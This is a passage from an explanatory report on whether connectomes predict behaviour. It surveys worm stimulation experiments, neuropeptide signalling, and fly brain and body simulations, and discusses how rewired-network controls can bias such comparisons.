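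Randi and colleagues measured how signals spread between neurons in the worm's head. They engineered worms so that a pulse of light could activate any single neuron while a fluorescent protein showed the calcium level, a sign of activity, in all the others. They held each worm still and stimulated a different neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, about 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The remaining 94% include many pairs whose results were too variable to classify either way.

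Pairs of neurons with a direct synaptic connection were more likely to show a response than pairs linked only through other neurons. But a large fraction of the directly connected pairs met the researchers' test for having no functional connection.

A signal can also take indirect routes, so the synapse count between two neurons is not a fair prediction of the response. Randi and colleagues therefore built a connectome-constrained model that included every route. It used synapse counts for the strength of each connection, gene expression for its sign, and standard assumptions about timing. They compared the predicted and measured responses using *R*², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a prediction no better than guessing the average response for every pair. The model scored below 0, even after they rescaled its predictions to fit as well as possible. Agreement improved when they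 fitted the strengths and signs of the existing connections to the measurements, but remained poor.

Part of the mismatch came from signals that bypass synapses. The researchers repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in *unc-31*, a gene neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other modulators from dense-core vesicles. Signals in these mutants matched the anatomy somewhat better. For example, the neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would not respond. All three have receptors for peptides that RID releases, and in the mutants their responses shrank or vanished.

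Randi and colleagues searched for similar cases and found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms but not in the mutants. They think the true number is higher. Peptides can also reverse the expected sign of a connection. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases a peptide.

The experiment has weaknesses. The worms could not move, and the genetic changes had already made them sluggish. Their average speed was at most 0.03 millimeters per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The model's poor score could also be partly due to wrong assumptions about timing or nonlinearity. But the RID result and the failure of some directly connected pairs to respond don't depend on the model.

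### One wiring diagram, several circuits

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts more than 300 neuropeptides in the worm, along with about 150 receptors of the main type that detects them. In 2023, Beets and colleagues tested which peptides activate which receptors and found 461 working pairs. Some receptors respond to only one peptide, while others respond to several. Biologists have combined such pairs with data on which neurons make each peptide and receptor to draw a second map, which shows which neurons could signal to which others without a synapse. The map includes hub neurons with very many peptide links. One predicted hub is AVD, the interneuron from the touch circuit, which appeared often among the 53 pairs that Randi and colleagues found.

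In a 2013 review, *From the connectome to brain function*, Cornelia Bargmann, who studies worms, and Eve Marder, who studies crabs, argued that modulators help select among the circuits possible in one wiring diagram. In the notation used earlier, the parameters *θ* depend on the modulators present, *m*, and behavior becomes *F*(*W*, *θ*(*m*), *x*). Suppose a sensory neuron connects to two others, one that starts a turn and one that keeps the worm going straight. If a peptide released during hunger makes the turning neuron more excitable, and another released after feeding makes the straight-ahead neuron more excitable, the same smell makes a hungry worm turn and a fed worm go straight. On this view, the connectome is necessary because it limits the possible circuits, but it shows both connections in either case and cannot show which circuit is operating.

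Recordings from moving worms are consistent with this. Atanas, Kim and colleagues tracked neural activity and behavior together in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023). They found that certain neurons change which aspects of behavior their activity reflects, depending on the animal's state. A shift in the activity of the rest of the network could also cause such a change, without any modulator altering a synapse.

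Randi and colleagues found that some of the peptide-dependent responses began in less than a second, so modulation can be fast, and peptides can act much like ordinary transmitters. This direct role adds to the one usually attributed to signaling outside synapses. *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025), a modeling study that includes the worm's synaptic and modulatory networks, describes the usual view that such signaling rarely generates large-scale activity by itself and instead alters the conditions under which the synaptic network switches between states.

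### Simulating a whole worm

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, set out to simulate the worm from its ion channels to its movement. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a simulated nervous system, based on the connectome, that drives a simulated body in fluid. Researchers have directly measured only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so the project infers many parameters from related channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but it does not yet learn or follow chemical or temperature gradients. Its nervous system also gets no feedback about how the body has moved, because signals travel only from the neurons to the body. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* includes the 1985 touch circuit among the findings for validating its models.

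BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, closes that loop. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. As the simulated worm moves, it senses changes in its surroundings, and it zigzags toward an attractive chemical. But the connectome did not supply most of the settings. The team checked its model neurons against electrical recordings from five real neurons, assigned settings to the rest by functional group, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. Other settings might fit equally well, as in the crab models. None of the worm simulations that the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reviewed included neuropeptides.

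Some models cover less of the animal but rely more on measurement. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates a core group of the neurons that command movement, with input from over a hundred others. Its connections come from the connectome and its physiological parameters from recordings. It reproduces the worm's apparently random switching between forward and backward movement.

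Researchers can also predict a worm's activity without using its wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best network forecast neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates, from how quickly errors fell as they added data, that forecasting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts the worm's movements from its neural activity, and its neural activity from its movements. Because each experiment records only some of the neurons, the model does not try to learn how they drive one another. It treats them as independent once the worm's behavior is known, and it still predicts movement from recordings it was not trained on.

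### The connectome with fitted strengths

The best evidence for the wiring comes from a model that uses the same kind of stimulation data as Randi and colleagues. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, first posted in 2024 and revised in May 2026, starts from a linear model in which one neuron can directly influence another only if the connectome contains a synapse between them. The researchers fitted the connection strengths to recordings from stimulated worms, then activated neurons in the model and compared its responses with recordings from worms not used in the fitting.

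The model scored 92% relative to how reproducible the worms' responses were, which is a different scale from the *R*² of Randi and colleagues. Worms do not respond identically each time, so no model can predict a new worm's responses perfectly. If the responses of two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.50, for example, a score of 92% would correspond to a correlation of 0.46 between model and worms.

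Two comparisons suggest that the wiring itself contributed to this success. The model did much worse when the researchers shuffled the connectome while keeping the number of allowed connections the same, and it did no better when they also allowed connections that the connectome lacks. The model also explained responses between neurons with no direct synapse as signals passing through intermediate neurons.

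That last result is hard to reconcile with the 53 pairs that seem to communicate only by peptides. Perhaps peptide signals contribute too little to the average response to affect the score. Or the fitting may have attributed some of them to chains of synapses, since a linear model with adjustable strengths can often compensate for a missing link by strengthening an indirect route. Testing a model fitted to normal worms on *unc-31* mutants could help decide between these explanations. If the model's synapses are reproducing the effects of peptides, it should predict the wrong responses in the mutants.

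Randi and colleagues had shown that synapse counts and standard assumptions do not predict how signals spread. The fitted model indicates that the connectome still greatly restricts the possibilities, once someone has measured activity and used it to set the connection strengths. But the model predicts neural activity in stimulated worms and does not explain why a worm turns toward food.

### Why the map fell short

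Missing measurements are the best-supported explanation for the shortfall. The worm's wiring is fully known, but its neurons, unlike the crab's, are so small that recording from them with electrodes became possible only recently and remains difficult. Imaging can record many more cells at once, yet the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* found no dataset that covers at least 90% of a worm's neurons. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed filling much of this gap by systematically stimulating every neuron, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. The success of the fitted model suggests that such data would help.

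The worm's behavior also depends on its body and surroundings. White and colleagues note that a crawling worm needs a thin film of water to hold it against a surface. If the film is thicker than the worm, the worm is no longer held down and makes no progress, although its wiring is unchanged. The moving body also sends feedback to the nervous system, so a model without that feedback, or an experiment on an immobilized worm, omits part of what produces the behavior. But a realistic body may make a poor model of the nervous system look good, a concern that also applies to attempts to drive a simulated fly body with the worm's connectome.

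Differences between individuals seem less important, at least for average behavior. Worms vary in their wiring, and Randi and colleagues saw responses change in size, and sometimes in sign, between animals and between trials in the same animal. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that each worm's neural dynamics are unique and that some worms habitually roam more than others. But the touch circuit and the predictions about PDB were based on maps of a few worms and also held for others, and the fitted model predicted responses in worms that weren't used to fit it. Variation may matter more for explaining why one worm roams more than another.

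Even complete measurements might not tell biologists what the nerve ring computes. For touch, they knew from the start that the circuit had to move the worm away from the stimulus, so they could look for connections that would do it. Food-seeking was less obvious, and Emmons explains that researchers first had to describe the behavior more precisely. A worm following a chemical gradient alternates between runs and turns. Runs become more likely when conditions improve and turns when they worsen, but the timing of any one turn is unpredictable. This description, which came from watching worms, belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, and researchers can use it to search the connectome for specific features, such as neurons that compare the present concentration with a recent one.

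Defenders of connectomics can fairly reply that its founders never promised anatomy would be enough. Brenner wrote in 1973 that behavior is "very remote from the elementary actions of genes", and wanted the wiring diagram as one part of a program that also included mutants and behavioral tests. Ankeny (2001) places the early worm work in a descriptive tradition, whose products are valuable because later experiments and explanations depend on them. For example, researchers needed the reconstructions to know which cells to kill in the laser experiments on touch.

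Emmons stresses that a complete map also lets biologists rule out explanations. With a partial map, an unexplained response could always be due to an undiscovered synapse. Because the connectome showed only weak and indirect routes from RID to the cells that responded to it, the strange responses pointed the researchers toward peptides. Brenner's reply to the skeptics was right, or nearly right, about the wiring, but the worm also sends signals that don't travel through it.

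## Simulations run from the fly's wiring diagram

In the worm, a model built from synapse counts, predicted signs and standard timing failed to predict how signals spread. Similar models have worked much better in the fruit fly, correctly predicting what some neurons do before anyone tested them.

Dorkenwald and colleagues' map of 139,255 neurons covers only the brain. The neurons that move the legs are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, which researchers had mapped separately. About 1,300 neurons carry signals from the brain to the cord and about 1,800 carry signals the other way, but researchers had matched only a minority of them across the separate maps. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) presents a map of both parts in a single female fly, the first to cover the whole central nervous system of an animal with limbs.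 Researchers can use it to trace a path from a sensory neuron in the head to a motor neuron for a leg.

### Feeding and grooming with almost nothing fitted

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons from an earlier version of the brain map. Most of the neurons missing from that version were photoreceptors, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

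Every neuron in the simulation follows the same simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts (mV). Excitatory input raises the voltage, inhibitory input lowers it, and without input it drifts back to rest. At −45 mV the neuron fires a spike and resets. In symbols:

rate of change of *v* = (*v*₀ − *v* + *g*) / 20 ms

rate of change of *g* = −*g* / 5 ms

Here *v* is the voltage, *v*₀ is its resting value and *g* is the recent synaptic input. When a neuron with *n* synapses onto this one fires, *g* rises by *n* × 0.275 mV if the sender is excitatory and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. Because *g* fades before the voltage can fully respond, a single spike has to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Most connections have far fewer synapses, so a neuron usually needs many inputs close together in time to fire.

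All of these numbers came from earlier recordings and models except the 0.275 mV per synapse. The researchers chose that value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), to about 80% of its maximum rate. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, unlike its other predictions.

To test the model's predictions, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for the movement that MN9 controls. The model predicted the movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. Of the 95 types that it predicted would do nothing, four produced the movement. The model was thus right for 95% of the types and identified 10 of the 14 that produced the movement. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87%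 of the types but would have identified none of those 14.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e would inhibit MN9, though too weakly to cancel a strong sugar signal. Experiments on flies confirmed both points, although researchers had thought these neurons promoted attraction to low salt. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna, JO-CE and JO-F, connect to a neuron that triggers grooming. JO-CE makes 103 synapses onto it and JO-F makes 78, but the model predicted that only JO-CE would activate it strongly, and recordings agreed. In the model, JO-F does not strongly activate the grooming neuron because it also excites three neurons that inhibit it. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation in flies.

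Of the 164 predictions, 91% matched the experiments, and 84% matched when the 106 cell types were excluded. The results depended on the wiring, since sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations when the researchers shuffled the connection weights.

The exact synaptic strength mattered less than whether synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. Raising or lowering the strength by 30%, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, reduced accuracy to 88% and 85%. When the researchers made glutamate excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the test of 106 types rose from 1% to 16%.

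This tolerance need not contradict the crab models, where circuits with the same synapses produced different rhythms or none, because the fly predictions are coarser. They mostly concern whether activating one group of neurons makes another group fire, while the pyloric rhythm depends on when each neuron fires. Shiu and colleagues say that their model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate and that it may simulate precise timing poorly.

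The model's errors also show what the map lacks. Activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom silences a second inhibitory neuron that inhibits the feeding pathway. Neurons in the model don't fire without input, so there is no ongoing activity for Phantom to suppress. The model also wrongly predicted that Usnea, another cell type, would have no effect on feeding. The researchers suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, and when they disabled a gene it needs to make them, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

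### Training the unmeasured parameters on a task

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same settings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead let the settings differ between cell types. They modeled the motion-detecting part of the optic lobe, the fly's visual center, and searched for settings that would make the model detect motion.

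The optic lobe suits this approach because it repeats. Behind each facet of the eye is a column with much the same types of cell. The researchers assembled a local wiring diagram of 64 cell types and repeated it across 721 columns, which gave 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The weight of each connection is

*w* = *α* × *σ* × *N*

where *N* is the number of synapses in the connectome, *σ* is the sign, mostly inferred from gene activity, and *α* is the strength of a single synapse. *α* is the same for every connection between a given pair of cell types. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell onto a T4 cell are therefore exactly twice as strong as five, but five synapses from a Tm3 cell onto a T4 cell could be stronger or weaker than either.

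The model has 604 values of *α*. Each cell type also has a resting voltage and a time constant. One large type counts as two because the researchers modeled two of its parts separately, so there are 65 of each. This gives 604 + 65 + 65 = 734 free parameters. Without the connectome, even a model with the same repeating layout would have had about three million.

The researchers trained the parameters on clips from *Sintel*, an animated film. A second, smaller network used the activity of the simulated neurons to estimate how each part of the image was moving. It received activity from only one instant at a time, so the fly circuit had to detect the motion. Training adjusted both networks to reduce the error in these estimates, without using recordings of neural activity. The researchers trained 50 models this way and compared them with recordings from 26 published studies.

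Some visual neurons respond more to light and others to dark. Taken together, the models predicted this preference correctly for all 32 cell types where it is known, and the model with the lowest error was right for 30. The models also identified the fly's well-known motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each type has four subtypes, one for each of four directions.

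Lappalainen and colleagues then removed information to see what these predictions depended on. Models with the full connectome but random values for the other parameters still predicted the preference for light or dark well, but did poorly on motion. Trained models given only which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. The signs of the connections were enough to predict the preference for light or dark. Knowing which individual cells connect was enough to predict how strongly T4 and T5 cells favor one direction over others, but predicting which direction they favor also required the synapse counts. So some properties of these neurons follow from the wiring and signs across a wide range of values for the other parameters, while predicting others requires both a detailed map and training on a task to set the remaining parameters.

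Even then, the 50 models did not all reach the same solution. In real flies, T4c, one of the four T4 subtypes, responds to upward motion. The models fell into three groups: T4c preferred upward motion in one (average task error 5.297), downward motion in another (5.316), and no direction in the third (5.357). The errors of the upward and downward groups differ by less than half a percent, so the circuit can perform the task almost equally well when this key cell prefers the opposite direction from the real one.

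In the upward group, T4c receives fast excitation from the center of its small field of view and slower inhibition from a point above the center, partly through a cell called Mi4. A bright edge moving up reaches the center first, and T4c responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, so it arrives in time to counter the excitation. Mi4 responds to light, while another inhibitory cell, Mi9, responds to dark. In the downward group, Mi4 and Mi9 swap these preferences, and T4c responds to downward motion instead.

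This is degeneracy, even though the model's connections, synapse counts and signs are all fixed. It is fairly easy to resolve with a recording. Recordings show that T4c prefers upward motion, and if researchers keep only the models that match, those models also have the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. Without such a recording, researchers can get some guidance from the task error. Models with lower errors generally matched the fly's motion detectors better, but the correlation was only 0.60.

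Lappalainen and colleagues suggest that the method works partly because brains are sparsely connected, which leaves fewer unknown connection strengths to fit. They tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections and their signs, then trained the copy's strengths from scratch on the same task. The responses of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a median correlation of 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80%. When the copies also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

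The researchers released the visual model as flyvis, and others have since retrained and stress-tested it. Physiologists have questioned how much detail such models can predict. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes recordings by Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford University from the medulla, a part of the optic lobe with at least 100 cell types. Many models assume that larger neurons respond to larger parts of the visual field, but the recordings did not show this. Cell types that shared inputs did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin thinks simulations can give a "sketch" of what a region does but are unreliable for individual cells. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes a similar limit for models such as the one by Shiu and colleagues, which uses simplified neurons without branches.

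### Fifteen pathways through the brain and nerve cord

The feeding model had one parameter, tuned using responses to sugar, and had been through a limited range of tests. Minnick and colleagues applied all of its settings, unchanged, to the newer map of the brain and nerve cord. Their network has 172,433 cells, including about 6,400 glia and other non-neuronal cells that have almost no synapses.

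They chose 15 pathways with known roles in behavior and wrote down three criteria for success before running the tests. First, activating the pathway had to change the activity of its target. Second, the effect had to fall by more than half in a rewired control, a network in which each neuron keeps the number and signs of its connections but has random partners. Third, the response had to fit what the pathway does in the animal.

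Seven pathways met all three criteria. Sugar activated MN9, and bitter taste suppressed that response. Neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fiber, the escape neuron, in two of the tests. A grooming command activated the front legs. The other two successes involved steering. The sugar result is not fully independent, because the synaptic strength was originally set using that response, though in another fly's connectome.

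Whether a pathway worked depended most on how much of the target's input it supplied. Pathways onto a single identified neuron worked at some level of stimulation if they supplied at least 2% of its input, and failed if they supplied 0.03% or less. Sugar-sensing neurons on the legs, for example, supply 0.02% of MN9's input and did not activate it. One visual pathway that supplied 2.2% failed the official test but worked when the researchers stimulated it more strongly. The 2% boundary probably doesn't apply exactly to real flies, because it depends on the model's synaptic strength and firing threshold.

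The last step of the escape pathway worked only with a connection added by hand to replace the missing electrical synapse. With that connection at twice the smallest strength that worked, the jump muscle's motor neuron fired once for every spike in the giant fiber.

The two steering successes are weaker than they look, because in both cases the simulated body would turn the wrong way. Activating DNa02, a neuron that runs from the brain to the nerve cord, makes a living fly turn toward the activated side, because the legs on that side take shorter steps. In the model, activating DNa02 increased the drive to those legs. This met the criterion written in advance, but it would turn the simulated body away from the activated side. The same was true of PFL3, a group of neurons that steers through the central complex.

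This is probably because the model starts out silent, so a pathway has no leg activity to reduce. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron weak random input, DNa02 reduced the drive on its own side, though the effect narrowly missed the threshold for success. But the same input pushed the response to sugar below its own threshold. Background activity therefore helps some pathways and harms others, and a realistic model would need the right activity in each part of the network.

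### An odor code with too many active cells

The network differed most from the real fly in its response to odors. Receptor neurons in the antennae send signals to the antennal lobe, where projection neurons relay them to the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body. In a real fly, an odor activates only 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells, so different odors activate largely different cells. This helps the fly learn about one odor without changing its response to others.

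In the simulation, two test odors that used entirely different receptors each activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, and 90% of the most active cells were the same for both. Minnick and colleagues traced the problem to 105 local neurons in the antennal lobe. These neurons and the projection neurons excite each other. Once this loop started, it kept going, and 67% of the Kenyon cells fired even with no odor.

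In real flies, much of the excitation from these local neurons passes through electrical synapses, and inhibition is stronger than excitation between the lobe's odor channels. The model has no electrical synapses and treats every chemical synapse from these cells as full-strength excitation. Reducing the output of the 105 neurons to 15% of its original strength lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to about 6%. Across eight odors, the share ranged from 5 to 17%. The model also wrongly treats the APL neurons as excitatory, but making them inhibitory reduced the share only to 42%, so this error was a smaller part of the problem.

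The researchers decided in advance how to choose the reduction, but their rule targeted the measured range, so the corrected odor code is a fit to data rather than a prediction. The correction does show that a wiring diagram of chemical synapses alone is badly misleading in the antennal lobe. Eve Marder told The Transmitter that leaving out electrical synapses can hide many parallel pathways.

### What the simulated body adds

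Minnick and colleagues also connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body, and placed the simulated fly in nine arenas with walls and a total of 32 odor sources. It reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% with the rewired control and about 7% for a random walk at the same speed.

The simulated fly's navigation depends heavily on two rules that the researchers wrote by hand, as well as on the wiring diagram. One rule converts odors and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons. The other converts the network's activity into movement by counting the spikes of each leg's motor neurons every 50 milliseconds and using the count to set the size of that leg's steps. A controller built into the body model supplies the stepping rhythm.

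The movement rule also handles steering. It takes the difference in odor strength between the left and right of the head directly from the arena. From the network it takes the valence, a number based on the spikes of mushroom body neurons that promote approach minus the spikes of those that promote avoidance. If the valence is positive, the fly turns toward the odor because the rule shortens the steps on the side where the odor is stronger, multiplying them by

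1 − 0.8 × *e* × *v*

where *e* is the size of the odor difference, from 0 to 1, and *v* is the valence. The result cannot go below 0.3.

The intact network had an average valence of 1.41, so when *e* is 1, the steps on the stronger side shrink to the minimum of 0.3 and the fly turns sharply. The rewired network had a valence of 0.11, so the steps shrink only to 0.91 and the fly hardly turns. This difference in turning accounts for much of the gap between 95% and 18%.

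An experiment in a smaller arena with three odor sources confirms that steering depends little on the network. Without its mushroom body, the fly reached none of the sources. When the researchers replaced the valence with a constant 1.44, the same damaged fly reached all three every time, and the rewired fly reached an average of 2.55. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the connectome does not compute the turn. It contributes by carrying activity from the odor receptors to the mushroom body's output with enough strength and the right balance of approach and avoidance, which the rewired networks mostly failed to do.

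The fly also needed sensory feedback to reach the sources. The researchers recorded a successful fly's leg commands and replayed them from a slightly rotated starting position, ignoring the network's output. The fly reached only 2% of the sources, compared with 94% from the same position with feedback. This result doesn't depend on whether the commands came from the wiring or from the rules.

The researchers also simulated learning by weakening the synapses from active Kenyon cells onto certain output neurons, as dopamine does in real flies during punishment. The valence became negative, and the fly avoided an odor it had previously approached. In the original network, this also happened when the "punishment" came without any odor, because the Kenyon cells were always active. Only the version with the reduced antennal lobe synapses learned to avoid an odor specifically because it came with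 punishment. The avoidance also depended on how the researchers defined valence. When they used the total activity of all the output neurons instead, 19 of 20 trained flies still went to the odor.

A better test of the wiring is to switch off the steering rules and activate single neurons, so that the fly turns only if the motor neurons drive its left and right legs differently. With the odor receptors active, stimulating the left DNa01, another steering neuron, turned the fly 116° to the left, and stimulating the right one turned it 150° to the right. Real flies also turn toward the stimulated side. In the rewired controls, stimulating either neuron turned the fly left. With the receptors silent, stimulating the left DNa01 turned the fly with the original wiring the wrong way, again because steering works by reducing activity that is already present. Other neurons did less well. DNa02 clearly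 turned the fly toward the stimulated side only when the researchers stimulated the right one with receptor activity at a moderate level.

The wiring may also be able to supply the stepping rhythm that the body model now provides. Minnick and colleagues cite separate simulations of the nerve cord connectome that identified a small circuit generating the walking rhythm.

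## Control tests: rewired networks, retrained models and a worm brain in a fly body

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), published in eLife in August 2026, connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a physics model of a fly's body. The simulated fly walked with highly realistic joint angles and leg coordination, even though worms have no legs.

### How a worm's wiring can move a fly's legs

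Brunton and colleagues set the strength of each worm connection from its synapse count and its sign from the sending neuron's transmitter, and did not adjust the network further. The fly body has 148 sensors that measure the angles of the legs and body and how these change. The researchers connected these sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial network, the decoder, took the activity of the worm's motor neurons as input and sent commands to the 42 actuators that move the fly's legs. They trained only the decoder, using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the decoder received a higher score the more closely the fly body copied the recorded movements of real walking flies.

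The worm network's activity only has to differ from one part of the stride to the next for the decoder to learn which leg movement should go with each pattern. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would work just as well, and they conclude that their model reveals nothing about worms or flies.

The preprint was a reply to Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, it was posted two weeks after Eon claimed to have "uploaded" a fly's brain and showed it moving a simulated body on video. Eon had also used deep reinforcement learning to connect brain and body, and had not published the details. Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the fly vision model flyvis, told The Transmitter that any random network attached in this way might walk. Philip Shiu, who led the feeding simulation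 and now heads engineering at Eon, agreed that the company's model is not a full copy of a fly.

eLife's editors rated the evidence for the basic claim as solid, but the reviews published with *The digital sphinx* point out that the researchers never tried a random or shuffled network. One reviewer noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder might be using a real rhythm generator in the worm's wiring. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in their simulated worm neurons to signals from the stepping legs, which makes this less likely, but a shuffled connectome would have tested it directly. Another reviewer suspected that a worm connectome would do worse at behaviors such as visual navigation. The same reviewer asked how anyone could have recognized the model as meaningless if it had contained a fly's brain instead of a worm's.

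### What a rewired control keeps

The usual test is to shuffle the connections and see whether the behavior persists. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on walking, with no trained decoder. They simulated the roughly 10,000 neurons that control the legs in each of two male flies, switched on the two neurons that start forward walking, and recorded the activity of the motor neurons.

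At each joint of a walking leg, the muscles that straighten it alternate with the muscles that bend it. The researchers measured this alternation in 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups:

*S* = average of −*r* over the 20 pairs

where *r* is the correlation between the activity of the two groups' motor neurons. A pair counts as zero if either group is barely active. *S* is 1 if every pair alternates perfectly and negative if opposing muscles tend to work together.

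In one fly, 19 of 40 rewired networks could reach a stronger rhythm than the real wiring, and in the other, 8 of 30 could. But none alternated opposing muscles as well as the real networks, which had an *S* of 0.31 and 0.17, compared with 0.15 and 0.08 for the best rewired networks. A stepping rhythm in a simulated fly is therefore poorer evidence for its wiring than the alternation of opposing muscles.

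Guan and colleagues also found that in the real wiring, a neuron that excites the motor neurons of one muscle tends to inhibit those of the opposing muscle through an intermediate neuron. None of the rewired networks had this arrangement, called reciprocal innervation, which the physiologist Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago. The researchers then moved about a quarter of the motor neurons' input from one muscle group to the opposing group, while keeping the strength of each motor neuron's input nearly the same. Alternation disappeared, and the opposing muscles that remained active tended to be active at the same time. Exchanging connections within a muscle group left most of the alternation intact.

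The second fly showed the same pattern but missed some of the preregistered criteria. Fewer than half of the 20 pairs contributed to the score. The model also treats all neurons as identical and has no body or sensory feedback. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports a similar division in the fly larva. The number of connections per neuron and their weights largely determined the overall response, while the exact wiring determined where an input went.

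The result of a rewiring test depends on which features of the real wiring the control keeps. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) trained the connection strengths in a model of the whole fly brain to tell pictures of circles from pictures of stars. The network with the real wiring was right 64% of the time, compared with 70% for networks whose connections were shuffled freely. Free shuffling creates many long connections, which carry activity to nearly the whole brain in two steps. The real wiring did slightly better than shuffled networks that kept the fly's distribution of connection lengths.

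Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is efficient for the amount of wiring it uses, but in their tests, networks with the same total length of wiring and fewer, longer connections also outperformed it. The fly's advantage therefore holds only against networks that also have mostly short connections. Whether that comparison is fair depends on whether a fly could have grown the longer ones. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) describes another comparison whose outcome changed with how the control treated the boundary between the network and its sensory inputs and motor outputs.

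A control network can also start at a disadvantage. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, compared the flyvis wiring with random wiring on a motion task. When both networks started with parameters trained on the real wiring, the real wiring had a lower error after five more training steps, 0.514 against 0.698. When both started with the same random parameters, the random wiring's error was lower by 0.002. The real wiring still produced slightly less activity than the random wiring, but not less than a rewired control that kept each neuron's number of connections. Dhiman trained for at most ten steps, compared with about 250,000 for the published flyvis models, so the experiment cannot show which wiring would eventually learn better.

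### Three ways to set the unmeasured parameters

The same unfairness arises whenever researchers tune a simulation until it works and then shuffle its connections, because the shuffled network keeps parameters chosen for the original wiring. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Yeyuan Liu compared this practice with two alternatives. The first tunes each wiring separately and compares the best results. The second also tunes each wiring separately, but only within limits set by independent measurements of the animal.

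Tuning on the real wiring alone can make it look better even when wiring has no effect. Suppose that a wiring's score at each parameter setting is simply the roll of a die, with one die for the real wiring and another for the shuffled one. A researcher who keeps only the settings where the real wiring rolled a 5 or 6 will find that it averages 5.5. The shuffled wiring still averages 3.5 at those settings, so the real wiring appears to win by 2 points. Liu derived the size of this bias for two equally good wirings whose scores follow a bell curve:

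bias = *σ*(1 − *ρ*)*λ*

Here *σ* is the spread of the scores across settings, *ρ* is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and *λ* depends on how strict the selection is. *λ* is about 0.8 if half of the settings pass and about 1.75 if one in ten passes. If the two wirings always do well at the same settings, *ρ* is 1 and there is no bias.

To measure this effect, Liu took sets of shuffled networks, labeled one network in each set "real", and tuned the parameters on it. The mislabeled network appeared to have an advantage in all six sets. The advantage was only about 0.016 in models of the fly's odor-learning circuit, but 0.18 in one test of the compass circuit, which tracks the fly's heading. The real compass wiring had beaten the same kind of control by 0.42, so the bias could account for a large part of that result.

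A test on flyvis shows that reusing the original network's parameters after rewiring can give misleading results. Liu reflected every connection through the center of the eye's grid, which is equivalent to rotating the circuit by 180 degrees. The mirrored circuit can estimate motion almost as well as the original, with an error at most 0.07 higher in the typical model. But with the original's parameters and decoder, its error was 7.01, compared with 5.25 for the original and 5.77 for a network that always outputs no motion. The error was high because the mirrored circuit detects motion in the opposite direction, while the decoder was trained on the original. A circuit with scrambled spatial connections had an error of 5.74, so the test wrongly ranked the mirrored circuit below the scrambled one. The order was still wrong after 20,000 more training steps.

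In the fly simulations described in the previous section, Minnick and colleagues ran both the real and rewired networks with settings that Shiu and colleagues had chosen using a real fly's wiring. Those settings might therefore explain part of the gap between the two networks, which reached 95% and 18% of the odor sources. Guan and colleagues avoided this problem by searching the same 132 settings separately for each network.

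### A claim that survives and one that reverses

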